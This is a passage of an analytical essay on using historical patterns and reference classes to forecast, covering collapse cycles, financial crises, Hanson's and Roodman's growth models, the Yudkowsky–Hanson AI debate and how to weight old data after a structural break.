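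He adds an argument from probability. If pₙ is the chance that the pattern breaks during turn n, the chance that it never breaks is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

The pattern is certain to break eventually unless the chance of a break shrinks quickly enough from one turn to the next. A constant chance of 5 per cent per turn, for example, guarantees a break. If the chance starts at 5 per cent and halves each turn, the pattern has about a 90 per cent chance of lasting forever. Bostrom sees no reason to expect such a steep decline, and he has a point, because each rebuilt civilization has another chance to escape the cycle or destroy itself.

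A cycle that will eventually break can still last a very long time. If each 250-year turn has a 5 per cent chance of breaking the pattern, the pattern has a 36 per cent chance of surviving twenty turns, or 5,000 years. In any one turn, a prediction that the pattern will continue has a 95 per cent chance of being right. Bostrom accepts that humanity might go up and down in this way for many millennia. His reasoning is good evidence against eternal cycles, but forecasting the next turn requires knowing how fast the conditions behind it are changing.

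### Popper's more sweeping argument

The philosopher of science Karl Popper thought he could rule out predictions of history by logic alone. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he attacked theories such as Marxism, which he read as claiming to predict the course of history from scientific laws. He argued that nobody can predict that course, because it depends strongly on the growth of knowledge, which nobody can predict by rational methods. Anyone who could predict a future discovery, he reasoned, would already have made it. For example, someone who could set out next year's proof of a theorem line by line would have the proof today.

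Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper has defined future knowledge as what people will know later and do not know now. This definition implies that nobody has such knowledge now, but not that anyone ever will. The essay compares him to a professor who tells his students they will get some questions wrong because they can't know the right answer to questions they don't know the right answer to. This is true of any such questions, but doesn't prove that the exam contains one. People will very likely make discoveries no one expects. The reason to think so is that they have done so in the past, so this step in Popper's argument relies on the historical record.

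People may foresee some outcomes even if nobody can foresee all the important discoveries. In the early twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to build it. Forecasts can also remain accurate despite discoveries that nobody predicted. Demographers can estimate the number of people over eighty in 2040 fairly well because nearly all of them are already in their mid-sixties or older, although the number will depend partly on future medicine. More generally, Bostrom points out that predictability is a matter of degree. For example, people may know where a traveller will be five hours into a journey without knowing where she will be after one.

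Popper's argument would also have applied to ancient Egypt, whose future depended on things its people had yet to learn. Yet for many centuries an Egyptian could have correctly predicted that his grandchildren would farm much as he did. Bostrom quotes the economist Robert Heilbroner, who found no hint in the papyri and clay tablets of early states that anyone expected material life to change. New knowledge can make a forecast wrong only if it arrives before the forecast date and affects the outcome. Popper's argument therefore needs a premise about speed, as the argument about technology does, and does not follow from logic alone.

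Popper also claimed that non-repetitive events are the most striking part of history, according to Novack's *Understanding History*, a Marxist reply that quotes him. Financial crises are a good test of how far this is true.

### Eight centuries of financial crises

*This Time Is Different* (Reinhart and Rogoff, 2009) collects data on government defaults, banking crises and inflation in 66 countries over eight centuries. The two economists found that before each crisis, people said the old rules of valuation no longer applied, hence the ironic title. They heard similar claims while working at the International Monetary Fund in the early 2000s. People told them that Argentina was safe because it had fixed its currency to the dollar, Brazil because it had let its currency float, and Turkey because it was in Europe, but all three countries ran into serious trouble.

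The crises recur because of how people borrow. When money pours into a country, share and house prices rise and interest rates look low, so further borrowing seems safe. Much of the debt is short-term, so borrowers must keep renewing it. Suppose a company owns buildings worth £100 million and owes £90 million, which it must renew every three months. If property prices fall by 15 per cent, its buildings are worth less than its debt and lenders may refuse to renew. The company then has to sell buildings, which pushes prices down further and puts other borrowers in the same position. This can happen whether lenders send instructions by ship, telegraph or computer.

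Lenders are cautious after a default, but not forever. Reinhart and Rogoff note in *This Time is Different* (2008) that major defaults in a country usually come years or decades apart, which allows investors and officials to believe that the danger has passed. In *From Financial Crash to Debt Crisis*, they also find that banking crises help to predict government debt crises.

In late 2007, Reinhart and Rogoff applied the pattern to the United States. The country had a boom in house prices and credit and was borrowing heavily from abroad, as other countries had done before severe crises since the Second World War. They warned that if it continued to follow the pattern, house and share prices would fall sharply next. The stock market was still doing well at the time, and the falls came in 2008. The pattern did not hold for the dollar, which rose that year, although a country's currency normally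 falls when it is the source of a crisis.

The eight-century record of financial crises is the best evidence against a general rule that technology breaks cycles. Change was slow for most of those centuries, so they test the rule only weakly, but banking crises continued after 1800 in economies that were growing and changing quickly. Because the record includes only crises, it cannot show how often people said that this time was different and were right. It also cannot be used to date the next crisis. In 2009 Rogoff expected another within 50 to 75 years, or within 10 to 15 if governments paid too little attention.

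Repeated government default is one historical pattern that did end in rich countries. France defaulted about every thirty years for a couple of centuries up to 1800, and Spain defaulted fifteen times in all, but governments of rich countries now seldom default. Reinhart and Rogoff say that countries graduate from serial default but not from banking crises. Stronger tax systems and the ability to borrow in their own currency probably did more than any invention to end repeated default in rich countries.

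### Which cycles the argument reaches

Whether the argument applies depends on what brings a particular pattern round again, and on how much technology changes that within one turn.

| Pattern | What brings it round | Effect of technology | Value of past turns today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrarian secular cycle | Hunger, disease and war after crowding | Food supply can outgrow population | Low, except in poor and isolated farming regions |
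| Desert groups conquering cities | United outsiders defeat a weakened army | Removed the outsiders' military advantage | Almost none |
| Too many candidates for high office | Deaths, ruin or reform reduce the surplus | Changes how a surplus builds up and shrinks | Show the direction, not the date |
| Fifty-year swing in violence | Grandchildren forget | Probably small | As good as before, but weak from the start |
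| Banking crises | Confidence and borrowing recover | Small | Good for warning signs, poor for dates |

The argument is strongest against long cycles that depend on food, land or military technology, and much weaker against short cycles and those that depend on debt, memory or rivalry. The same invention may end one pattern without affecting another, so Greer's claim that civilizations follow the same stages at any technological level needs separate evidence for each mechanism.

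Technology can also create new patterns. *A Trap at the Escape from the Trap* argues that countries risk political instability just as they escape the poverty that Malthus described. Turchin explains that this can happen because population growth speeds up during the escape, and twenty to twenty-five years later unusually many young adults are looking for work, many of them in cities, where it is easier to organise. A country normally makes this escape only once, so its own history offers no precedent. But the countries that have already escaped form a reference class for those that have not, and *A Trap at the Escape from the Trap* includes a forecast of instability in sub-Saharan Africa from 2015 to 2050.

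## Growth and evolution as a record of past breaks

Humanity's growth has sped up sharply at least twice, when people took up farming and when they industrialised. Forecasters have no similar case elsewhere to compare with humanity as a whole, so some use these earlier breaks as their reference class. They accept that a new technology may end the steady growth of the last two centuries, and look at how earlier periods of steady growth ended.

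### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) divides two million years of history into a few growth modes, long periods in which the economy, or a proxy for it in earlier times, doubles at a roughly steady pace. Hanson took most of his figures for world product, the value of everything people produce, from the economist Brad De Long. Nobody recorded output for most of that time, so De Long inferred it from population estimates, assuming that poor populations grow faster when people have slightly more to live on. Hanson replaced the oldest population figures with newer ones, based partly on genetics, which begin with about 10,000 people two million years ago. His series had 54 points.

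He then looked for a few steady growth rates that would fit those points. He preferred a version with three modes, and he added the growth of animal brains as an earlier step.

| Mode | What grew | Doubling time | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | Size of the largest brains | 34 million years | – |
| Hunting | World product | 224,000 years | 152-fold |
| Farming | World product | 909 years | 246-fold |
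| Industry | World product | 6.3 years | 144-fold |

The brain figure comes from fossils covering 550 million years. Hanson included it because a human economy could not begin until some land animal had hands and a large enough brain.

To forecast the next mode, he assumed that it would speed growth up by about as much as an earlier one had. A doubling time of 6.3 years is about 329 weeks, so

329 ÷ 246 ≈ 1.3 weeks

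329 ÷ 152 ≈ 2.2 weeks

329 ÷ 144 ≈ 2.3 weeks

Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate", but the precision depends on the curve he chose. When he added the modes together, he needed an extra one, with a doubling time of 58 years, to cover the slow start of industrialisation, and the last mode then doubled every 15 years. This version fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent instead of 1.7. But it splits the Industrial Revolution into a 15-fold and a 4-fold speed-up, so the next doubling time could be anything from about three weeks to four years. In a later revision, Hanson (2000) wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time measured in days.

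The timing is even less certain. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 retelling of the argument for IEEE Spectrum, Hanson counted nine doublings of the economy under hunting, seven under farming and ten so far under industry. If every mode lasts for a similar number of doublings, the next one is already overdue. If industry lasts for sixteen doublings, as the growth of brains did, the next mode arrives around 2075. The different ways of counting in his earlier paper gave dates from 1963 to 2162. Hanson also wrote in 2008 that the economy would soon double in "a week to a month", but dividing the article's 15-year doubling time by its speedup factors of 60 and 250 gives three weeks to three months.

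Hanson tested his models by fitting them only to data from before 1900. The version with four modes predicted that world product would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. His preferred version predicted 22-fold growth. He had chosen both formulas knowing how the century turned out, so neither prediction was a real forecast.

The years since then are a fairer test. In Hanson's preferred version, the industrial part of the economy overtakes the older part in 2020. The growth rate in his formula is then the average of the farming and industrial rates, which would double the economy about every twelve and a half years. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, reports that world product took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019. Growth was therefore well below what the model implied, so a doubling time of 6.3 years is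 a doubtful starting point for a forecast.

### What would make the pattern continue?

Bartha's standard for analogies requires a pattern in the ratios to have a cause that could operate again. Hanson suggested that a new way of growing may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, or that a larger economy gives people more chances to discover one. Either would explain why transitions are rare and why each followed a long period of growth, but not why the speed-up should be about a hundredfold each time.

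In 2008 he gave a more specific reason to expect another transition. A large improvement in one industry hardly affects total growth, because each industry is a small part of the economy. But about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes to wages, so an invention that replaced human labour would affect almost everything. Manufacturers could make new workers in far less time than it takes to raise and educate a child, and those workers would keep getting cheaper as computing did.

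Machines that do human work could plausibly speed up growth, by an amount that would depend on how quickly people could build them. This causal argument does not rely on the history of farming. The hundredfold figure comes only from the earlier transitions, which had different causes. Farming let people get more food from the same land, while industry added engines and organised science.

### A single accelerating curve

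Roodman used a similar record without dividing it into modes. In simplified form, his equation is

growth rate = s × yᴮ

where y is world product and s is a constant. If B is zero, the economy grows at a steady rate. If B is greater than zero, a larger economy grows faster. There is a simple reason to expect this, since more people have more ideas and everyone can use the same idea at once.

Roodman estimates that B is 0.55, using figures going back to 10,000 BC. Each doubling of the economy then multiplies its growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, so the next doubling takes only 68 per cent as long. If one doubling takes 20 years, the next takes 13.7 years, then 9.3, then 6.4, and the whole infinite series takes about 63 years. The equation therefore predicts infinite output on a definite date. Roodman adds random shocks, such as an epidemic that delays an invention, so his model gives a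 range of dates, with a median of 2047.

He knows that infinite output is impossible, and concludes that the world economy may be less stable than its recent record suggests. Output might rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or the economy might destroy a natural resource it needs and collapse. He points out that standard growth models produce steady growth only when economists assume it from the start. Actual growth has been steady, though, with American output per person rising by an average of 1.7 per cent a year since 1820.

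An earlier forecast of this kind has already failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the same sort of curve to two thousand years of population figures and predicted that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. By 2019 the population was growing by only about 1 per cent a year. The forecast depended on more output continuing to lead to more people, and the demographic transition, which no one could have foreseen from the older figures, ended that link.

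*Phase transitions and AGI* offers a way to revive the forecast. If AI can substitute for labour, people can turn extra output into extra workers again, and growth could return to the old curve. The forecast then depends mainly on whether AI can substitute for labour, which can't be determined by fitting a curve to the past. The link from population to ideas has some separate support, but the evidence is mixed. The economist Michael Kremer compared societies that had been cut off from one another and found that those that began with more people made faster technological progress, while Crafts and Mills found no such link in English data.

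Korotayev, who worked with Turchin on the 2020 assessment, draws the opposite conclusion to Roodman's from a similar curve. He fits one simple function to billions of years of growing complexity in living things and human societies. He thinks the date at which the function becomes infinite is more likely to mark the start of a slowdown. We can't tell from the curve alone which of them is right, because both accept that it must stop fitting at about that date.

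### Can the old data tell a curve from a staircase?

It would help to know whether growth sped up steadily or in a few jumps, but the researcher Ben Garfinkel doubts that anyone can tell. His *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* reviews research on growth before modern times, and Roodman and others debated his findings in the comments.

Most of the figures come from very few sources. According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), the economic historian Angus Maddison based his estimates for the period before 1500 heavily on a 1978 population atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. De Long took his population figures from Kremer, who used the same atlas. A forecaster who finds that Maddison's and De Long's figures for the distant past agree may therefore be comparing numbers from the same source.

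Even a good population estimate can give a very poor growth rate. Suppose historians think a region's population grew from 200 million to 260 million over a thousand years, or about 0.026 per cent a year. If the true starting figure was 240 million, the rate was only 0.008 per cent, and if it was 160 million, the rate was 0.049 per cent. An error of 20 per cent either way in the starting figure therefore gives a sixfold range of growth rates, which is easily enough to hide a real jump in growth or suggest one that never happened.

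In the discussion under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, Garfinkel says the most likely alternative to a smooth curve, in his view, is that growth in each era was irregular, with only a rough limit on its speed. For the period before farming, he expects human evolution and changes in climate to explain most of the changes in population size. He had also gathered radiocarbon research suggesting that farming sped up growth at different times in different regions. Adding such regions together can make several jumps look like one gradual acceleration.

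One commenter explained how farming could have produced a jump in growth. Total food is what people find plus what they grow. If the amount found stays level while the amount grown keeps doubling, the growth rate of the total hardly changes until farmed food makes up a large share, and then it rises quickly. The commenter thought an automated part of the economy might behave the same way, adding perhaps five percentage points to growth by the time it made up a tenth of the total.

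Roodman conceded that his curve, when fitted to data ending in 1700, gave only about a 10 per cent chance of world output being as high as it actually was in 1820. He now finds it quite plausible that growth speeds up in episodes, and he thinks those episodes may all be in the past. But he objected that people who favour the episodic view rarely say how large an error would count against it. Without such a rule, he noted, even a curve shaped like the Manhattan skyline would fit.

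He also thought Garfinkel had tested too narrow a claim. Garfinkel asked whether growth rates had risen in proportion to the size of the economy, which means B equals 1. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds roughly this pattern in De Long's data. But any B above zero eventually leads to infinite output, so showing that B isn't 1 would not refute Roodman's main result. This is correct, but careful researchers have estimated B at both 0.55 and about 1 from overlapping data, so the predicted date of the explosion deserves little trust.

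Holden Karnofsky relies on accelerating growth in his arguments about AI, but in *A note on historical economic growth* he calls the past data a reasonable though ambiguous fit. Garfinkel's objection weakens Hanson's forecast as well as Roodman's, because Hanson's ratio between hunting and farming depends on the oldest and worst figures.

Recent work also questions whether growth within a mode is exponential. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that productivity, or how much people produce from given amounts of labour and capital, rises by roughly equal amounts each year rather than equal percentages, and that the yearly amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it takes 50 years to double and another 100 to double again. *Is Growth Additive* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) reaches the same conclusion for many countries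 and periods, and finds that professional forecasts also follow the additive pattern. This doesn't refute Hanson, because total output also depends on population and investment. But it suggests that breaks can be much smaller than a hundredfold, and that percentage growth can slow between them.

### Major transitions in evolution

Some forecasters look further back, to the history of life. In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed eight changes, including the joining of genes into chromosomes and the origin of complex cells, many-celled organisms and human language. In most of them, units that had reproduced separately came to reproduce only as parts of something larger, as cells do in an animal's body. Several also changed how information passes from one generation to the next.

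Forecasters use the list of major evolutionary transitions to argue that the rules of change can themselves change. The list is good evidence for that, since natural selection among free-living cells would have been a poor guide to what cells do inside a body. It is much weaker evidence about when another transition will happen or how fast it will be, because the gaps between transitions are uneven and most transitions took millions of years. The list also can't show how often such transitions fail to happen, because biologists could exist only on a planet where they did happen.

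Natural selection has no foresight, and each intermediate form must survive and breed, whereas an engineer can scrap a design, borrow a part from an unrelated machine and copy a finished program in minutes. But evolution had billions of years and tested vast numbers of organisms at once in real conditions. Living things also build their own copies out of food, while a computer depends on mines, factories and power stations. An engineered transition could therefore be much faster than the transitions on the list, but it could also stop because people failed to supply something it needs.

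Evolution is more useful for showing what is physically possible. A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that people could know heavier-than-air flight was possible before the Wright brothers, because birds fly. Human brains likewise show that matter can be arranged to think as well as a person does. But birds did not show how to build an aeroplane or when someone would succeed.

### From ape to human

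Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference in ability comes from how the brains work. Humans then outcompeted species that had been around for millions of years longer. If a modest change in design from ape to human brains had such effects, he argues, a machine with a better design might overtake people just as decisively.

Hanson attributes human success mainly to what people have accumulated since they acquired language, including tools, habits and institutions. His growth figures give this view some support. People with brains much like ours have existed for roughly 300,000 years and lived by hunting and gathering for nearly all of that time. At Hanson's estimated pace, world product doubled little more than once before farming began. Growth then became more than two hundred times as fast without any comparable change in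 the brain, so greater intelligence alone evidently didn't bring rapid growth.

Chimpanzees have had as long as humans to accumulate culture, but they have never developed farming. A large store of culture may therefore require a human brain, even if it also takes a long time to build. A machine could start with everything people have written down, so it would not have to wait. It would then progress faster than early humans did, as Yudkowsky expects. But it would also depend on the accumulated knowledge that Hanson emphasises, and rival machines could use the same knowledge.

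The analogy also leaves out biological limits that shaped the brain. A human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and a larger head makes birth more dangerous. These limits do not apply to a computer, which can be the size of a warehouse if its owners can pay for the chips and electricity. So the human case cannot show whether better design or more hardware would improve a machine more. Yudkowsky took it as evidence for design, which later led him to one of his clearest mistakes about AI.

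### Reference class tennis

A forecaster can also put a transformation in a very different reference class. *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable*, a LessWrong post by the user taw, placed belief in a technological "singularity" among beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil. According to taw, there have been many such beliefs, and their success rate is 0 per cent.

Yudkowsky called this kind of argument "reference class tennis" in his reply, *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. If he had to play, he wrote, he would compare self-improving AI with the origin of life and with the change from evolved to human design, and conclude that people who expect things to go on as before will look far too cautious. He then imagined how people would explain each possible outcome. If one AI suddenly pulled ahead, they would compare it to the origin of life; if the whole economy sped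 up, to the invention of agriculture; and if nothing happened, to failed prophecies of the apocalypse. Since each class seems obvious only after the event, none of them helps much beforehand.

taw's readers tried the same thing with cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later. taw had classed it with other promises of eternal life, all of which had failed. One reader put it with techniques for recovering from what people used to consider irreversible death, such as heart transplants. The same reader then raised an objection. All of his examples involved the heart, which is basically a pump, while cryonics has to preserve the information in a brain. This was more useful than the choice between classes, because it identified something that a doctor could investigate.

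The way Hanson and taw selected their cases also affects their conclusions. Hanson included only transformations that happened, so these cases can suggest how large a future one might be but not how likely a predicted one is to arrive. taw grouped predictions by theme rather than by the quality of the evidence behind them. taw's success rate of zero is also partly unavoidable, since nobody would have survived to record a correct prophecy of human extinction.

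To get a base rate from Hanson's record, a forecaster has to choose whether to count in years or in doublings of the economy. There have been two transitions in roughly 10,000 years, or about 2 per cent a century. There have also been two in 26 doublings, or about 8 per cent per doubling. At today's pace the economy doubles about five times in a century, which makes the chance of a transition in the next hundred years about 33 per cent (1 − (12/13)⁵). The two ways of counting therefore give probabilities that differ by a factor of more than fifteen. Hanson's idea that new modes require a larger economy favours counting doublings, but that is a causal argument and can't be derived from the base rate.

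The record also contains few transitions. Holtz objects in *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies* that two transitions in human history hardly show that there will be a coherent series, still less one that follows a simple formula. Ege Erdil replied that nobody can assume today's growth rate will last forever, either. This is fair, but it supports a wide range of forecasts rather than a doubling time of two weeks in particular.

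Other people count more breaks. A reader of *The Weak Inside View* proposed adding the evolution of many-celled life, and suggested that the internet might already be the next break. Hanson reasonably leaves out fire, writing and computers because they didn't change the growth rate of the whole economy. But that rule would also exclude animal brains, whose size is not a measure of output, and only two ratios would remain.

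### Does every generation plead an exception?

Hanson expected people to reject his comparison. In a 2008 post that Yudkowsky quotes, he wrote that people who rely on inside views usually justify doing so by arguing that the current case is exceptional, as they did when they thought the old rules no longer applied to the dotcom economy. He therefore told readers to expect similar excuses about the next transition, and recommended "a wary open mind".

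The warning has some force. Reinhart and Rogoff collected many such excuses from before financial crises, and Kahneman's textbook team had its own reasons to ignore the other teams. But these cases had many close precedents. Yudkowsky gives the example of students who expected to finish an essay 10 days before the deadline but finished one day before it, as they had on previous occasions. He compares such forecasts to drawing another ball from a barrel after many similar draws. The essays are exchangeable in the sense used earlier, but brains, hunters, farmers and factories are not, because they differ from one another at least as much as any of them differs from AI.

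A critic could also apply the warning to Hanson. The world economy has grown steadily for decades, so predicting that it will soon double every two weeks means claiming that the next few decades will be an exception. Hanson would correctly answer that there have been exceptions before, but anyone with a theory of why this time is different can point to some earlier break. The warning is a good reason to ask for evidence of an exception, and it applies equally to predictions of change and predictions of no change.

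Yudkowsky complained that Hanson's post made further argument look like vanity by saying that inside views better show off a person's knowledge. Hanson replied that he had spent a lot of time on Yudkowsky's arguments and that his own case had never rested only on the last three jumps. Yudkowsky agreed that Hanson usually kept debating.

### Scoring the 2008 debate

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* checks some of the two men's predictions years later. "FOOM" is Yudkowsky's word for a rapid increase in one AI's abilities as it improves itself. To avoid picking only good or bad predictions, the reviewer used a single source, the roughly 700-page book of their debate, which includes material up to 2013. The review covers only predictions on which strong evidence had arrived in the following fifteen years or so. For each one, the reviewer asked whose view would have left a believer more surprised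 by what happened.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI arrive before computer copies of human brains? | Yes | Probably not | Yudkowsky, slightly |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Will an advance in one AI project help the others? | Not much | Yes | Hanson |
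| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |

Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a human's. The reviewer contrasts this with the years from 2012 to 2020, when the computing power used to train leading systems doubled about every six months and most improvements depended on it. Because Yudkowsky had based his view partly on human evolution, the review counts against the lesson he took from ape and human brains.

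Other predictions were too unclear to score. Yudkowsky thought a good enough design could do without most human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero, which mastered the board game Go without studying any human games, was evidence for his view, while GPT-4, which OpenAI trained on a large share of human writing, was evidence for Hanson's. Yudkowsky also said later that he had predicted simple designs would work across many subjects, but the reviewer found no clear statement of this in the book.

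The reviewer concluded that Hanson did a little better, but thought anything from a draw to a large win for him was defensible. Some commenters disagreed with individual scores. One would have given Yudkowsky the question about sharing, because two language models still could not usefully pass what they had learned directly to each other. Another thought events had clearly favoured Yudkowsky on general designs and on AI arriving soon, and Hanson on computing power and large investments.

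Five scored predictions are a small sample, and three of them concern closely related questions about how AI research works. The reviewer also worded the predictions, chose which ones to include and admitted to skimming parts of the book. None of the predictions tests whether an AI can rapidly improve itself or whether the world economy will enter a new growth mode, so a forecaster could accept every score and still agree with either man on those questions.

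The reviewer's main lesson was not to rely heavily on abstractions that have yet to produce good predictions. This favours Hanson's use of ordinary economics, which led him to expect that AI designs would become more alike and that advances would spread. It doesn't favour his growth modes, because his preferred version of that model overestimated the pace of growth around 2020, its clearest test so far.

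## Why the value of old evidence usually falls by degrees

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about what the next break in growth would look like. Forecasters who agree that a break has happened still have to decide how much of the old record to use, and they usually do best by keeping only part of it.

Suppose a seaside hotel has thirty years of booking records when a motorway opens nearby. The records are less useful for forecasting bookings at other hotels the more those hotels differ from this one, so they might help a hotel along the beach a great deal and a ski lodge hardly at all. They are also less useful the further ahead the owner looks, since more can change in twenty years than in one. Each season after the motorway opens gives her new figures, so the old ones add less to what she knows, even though they are as accurate as ever. The loss also differs from one quantity to another.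 The motorway may double the number of weekend guests within a year but barely affect the share of guests who come in August, which depends on school holidays and the weather.

People who call evidence out of date often have only one of these losses in mind. The owner's records may be useless for planning the summer of 2046 but still useful when she hires staff for next July.

### How much weight should old data get?

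Suppose the owner wants to estimate the average number of guests on a summer Saturday. She has figures for n₁ Saturdays before the motorway opened and n₂ Saturdays since. The number of guests has variance s² from one Saturday to the next, and the motorway has shifted the mean by d. She puts weight w on the old average and 1 − w on the new one.

The old average misses the new mean by d, plus a random error with variance s²/n₁. The new average has only a random error, with variance s²/n₂. If these random errors are independent, the expected squared error of her estimate is

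w²(d² + s²/n₁) + (1 − w)²(s²/n₂)

More weight on the old average brings in more of the shift, while less weight leaves her more exposed to the noise in a few new figures. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best balance:

w = (s²/n₂) / (d² + s²/n₁ + s²/n₂)

The table gives this weight when she has 100 old Saturdays and measures everything in units of s. If the number of guests typically varies by 20, a shift of 0.5 means 10 guests.

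| Shift in the mean | 1 new Saturday | 5 new | 20 new | 100 new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.02 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |

The shift of 0.5 happens in a single day, but the old figures stay useful for many weeks. After one new Saturday, the expected squared error is 1 for an estimate from that Saturday alone, 0.26 for the old average alone, and 0.21 for the best mixture of the two. An owner who threw away her records on the day the motorway opened would have made her estimate much worse. The weight on old data also falls when there is no shift, because new data accumulate.

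However, the owner does not know d. If she knew its size and direction, she could add it to the old average and keep using every old Saturday. More realistically, she has only a rough idea of how large such shifts tend to be. If a rise and a fall seem equally likely, she can replace d² with its average over the possible shifts. For example, if shifts of 0.1 and 0.7 are equally likely, their squares average 0.25, so the weights are the same as for a shift of 0.5.

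She can also try to measure the shift, but this takes time. After one new Saturday, the difference between that figure and the old average is mostly noise. After twenty, the difference between the new and old averages has a standard error of about 0.25, so she can begin to detect a shift of 0.5. By then the best weight on the old average is only 0.16. The old data are therefore most useful when she knows least about how far off they are.

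Economists face the same problem when they choose how many years of data to use. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (2006) covers forecasts from a regression, an equation that predicts one quantity from others, when the equation changes at some date. The standard solution was to use only data from after the change. Pesaran and Timmermann prove that, under simplifying assumptions, adding some earlier data can make forecasts more accurate, because the gain from a larger sample can outweigh the bias from outdated data. The best share of earlier data is larger if the change is small, if few observations have arrived since, or if the data have become noisier. Their method chooses a starting date and gives every later observation equal weight, so it usually keeps less of the past than the formula above. With a shift of 0.5 and five new Saturdays, it would include only the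 last three Saturdays before the motorway opened.

Forecasters seldom know the size or the date of a real break. In Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations, the results depend heavily on the accuracy of the estimated date. They propose, among other remedies, combining forecasts that use different starting dates.

They also assume that no further break will occur before the date of the forecast. This matters in an example from the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, in which a country's economy has grown by 6 per cent a year for the past ten years, after a long period of growth at 2 per cent. If the slow period lasted fifty years and growth typically varies by three percentage points from year to year, the formula gives the slow period a weight of only about 0.05. That makes sense if the country has changed for good. But if it has been catching up with richer countries and has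 nearly finished, the old rate may be the better forecast. The choice depends on what caused the faster growth, which we can't tell from the two averages.

### The case for sudden thresholds

Some breaks do make old data nearly useless almost at once. With a shift of 3, a single new observation deserves nine times as much weight as a hundred old ones combined. Continuing to give the old figures most of the weight, out of caution or respect for a large sample, would be a serious mistake.

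A small change can also have a large effect if it crosses a threshold. Suppose that each person with a disease infects 0.95 others on average. A hundred cases then lead to about 8 new cases in the fiftieth round of infection. If a new variant raises the average to 1.05, they lead to about 1,150. The average has risen by only about a tenth, but a long record of outbreaks that all died out is now a dangerous guide to the next one.

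Past measurements of a cause may stay useful even when the record of past outcomes does not. A doctor who had measured the old reproduction number of 0.95 would have known that a slightly more infectious variant could spread, whereas someone who had only counted past outbreaks would have had no warning. The Malthusian model also has a threshold, the rate of invention above which wages keep rising, although in England the link between wages and population seems to have weakened over generations.

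The formula minimises the average squared error, which suits a hotel that can recover from a bad week. It suits a government much less well if one wrong forecast could make it lose a war. People who worry about thresholds are also right that such a government should prepare for a break it thinks unlikely, even if its best single forecast still relies mostly on the past.

### Patterns that could end in any year

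A pattern may end on a single day, yet a forecaster who doesn't know which day should lose confidence in it gradually. As with Bostrom's repeated collapses, the chances of getting through each period multiply, so with a constant yearly risk h the pattern still holds after t years with probability

(1 − h)ᵗ

If h, the yearly chance of a break, is 2 per cent, the probability that the pattern still holds is 0.82 after ten years and about 0.5 after 35. The forecaster expects one sudden break, but trusts the pattern a little less for each further year ahead.

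*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) uses the same arithmetic to show how risks accumulate. A 1 per cent chance of nuclear war each year becomes a 63 per cent chance over a century. The paper cites repeated findings that people underestimate how fast this happens. If so, they probably also overestimate how long familiar patterns will last.

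Forecasters are usually uncertain about the yearly risk that a pattern will break, so an old pattern deserves more trust than a new one, as long as the risk stays the same. Suppose a forecaster thinks at first that the risk is equally likely to be 1 or 3 per cent. If the pattern then survives for 35 years, the lower figure becomes about twice as likely as the higher one. But if a new technology raises the risk from 2 to 4 per cent a year, the chance of surviving another 35 years falls from about 0.5 to 0.24, and the pattern's long record can't be used to predict that change.

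According to Tetlock and colleagues, optimists about long-range forecasting argue that giving the past no weight implies being completely certain that an abrupt break has destroyed its value. Few people who distrust the past would claim to be that certain.

### How accuracy falls with distance

Some forecasts hold up well over decades. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* includes a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000. The actual number was a little over 6.1 billion, so the forecast was about 3 per cent too high. Many other old forecasts are too vague to score, as Open Philanthropy explains, and some are about quantities that nobody can now find reliable figures for.

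Tetlock and colleagues had forecasts precise enough to check. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 had estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group had also estimated the chance that particular borders would change or regions secede. The researchers scored each forecast by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

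| Average error | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, forecasters | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Nuclear status, base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Errors grew about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear status. Part of the growth for borders came from there being more changes to predict at longer range, rather than from worse judgement. In the sample, 10 per cent of the possible border changes happened within five years and 23 per cent within 25. The base-rate rows allow for this by showing the error from giving every case the actual frequency, which nobody could have known at the time. On borders, the forecasters' error rose from about two-thirds of this baseline at five years to almost nine-tenths at 25, so their knowledge did lose value. On nuclear status,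 they did slightly worse than the baseline at five years but clearly better at 25.

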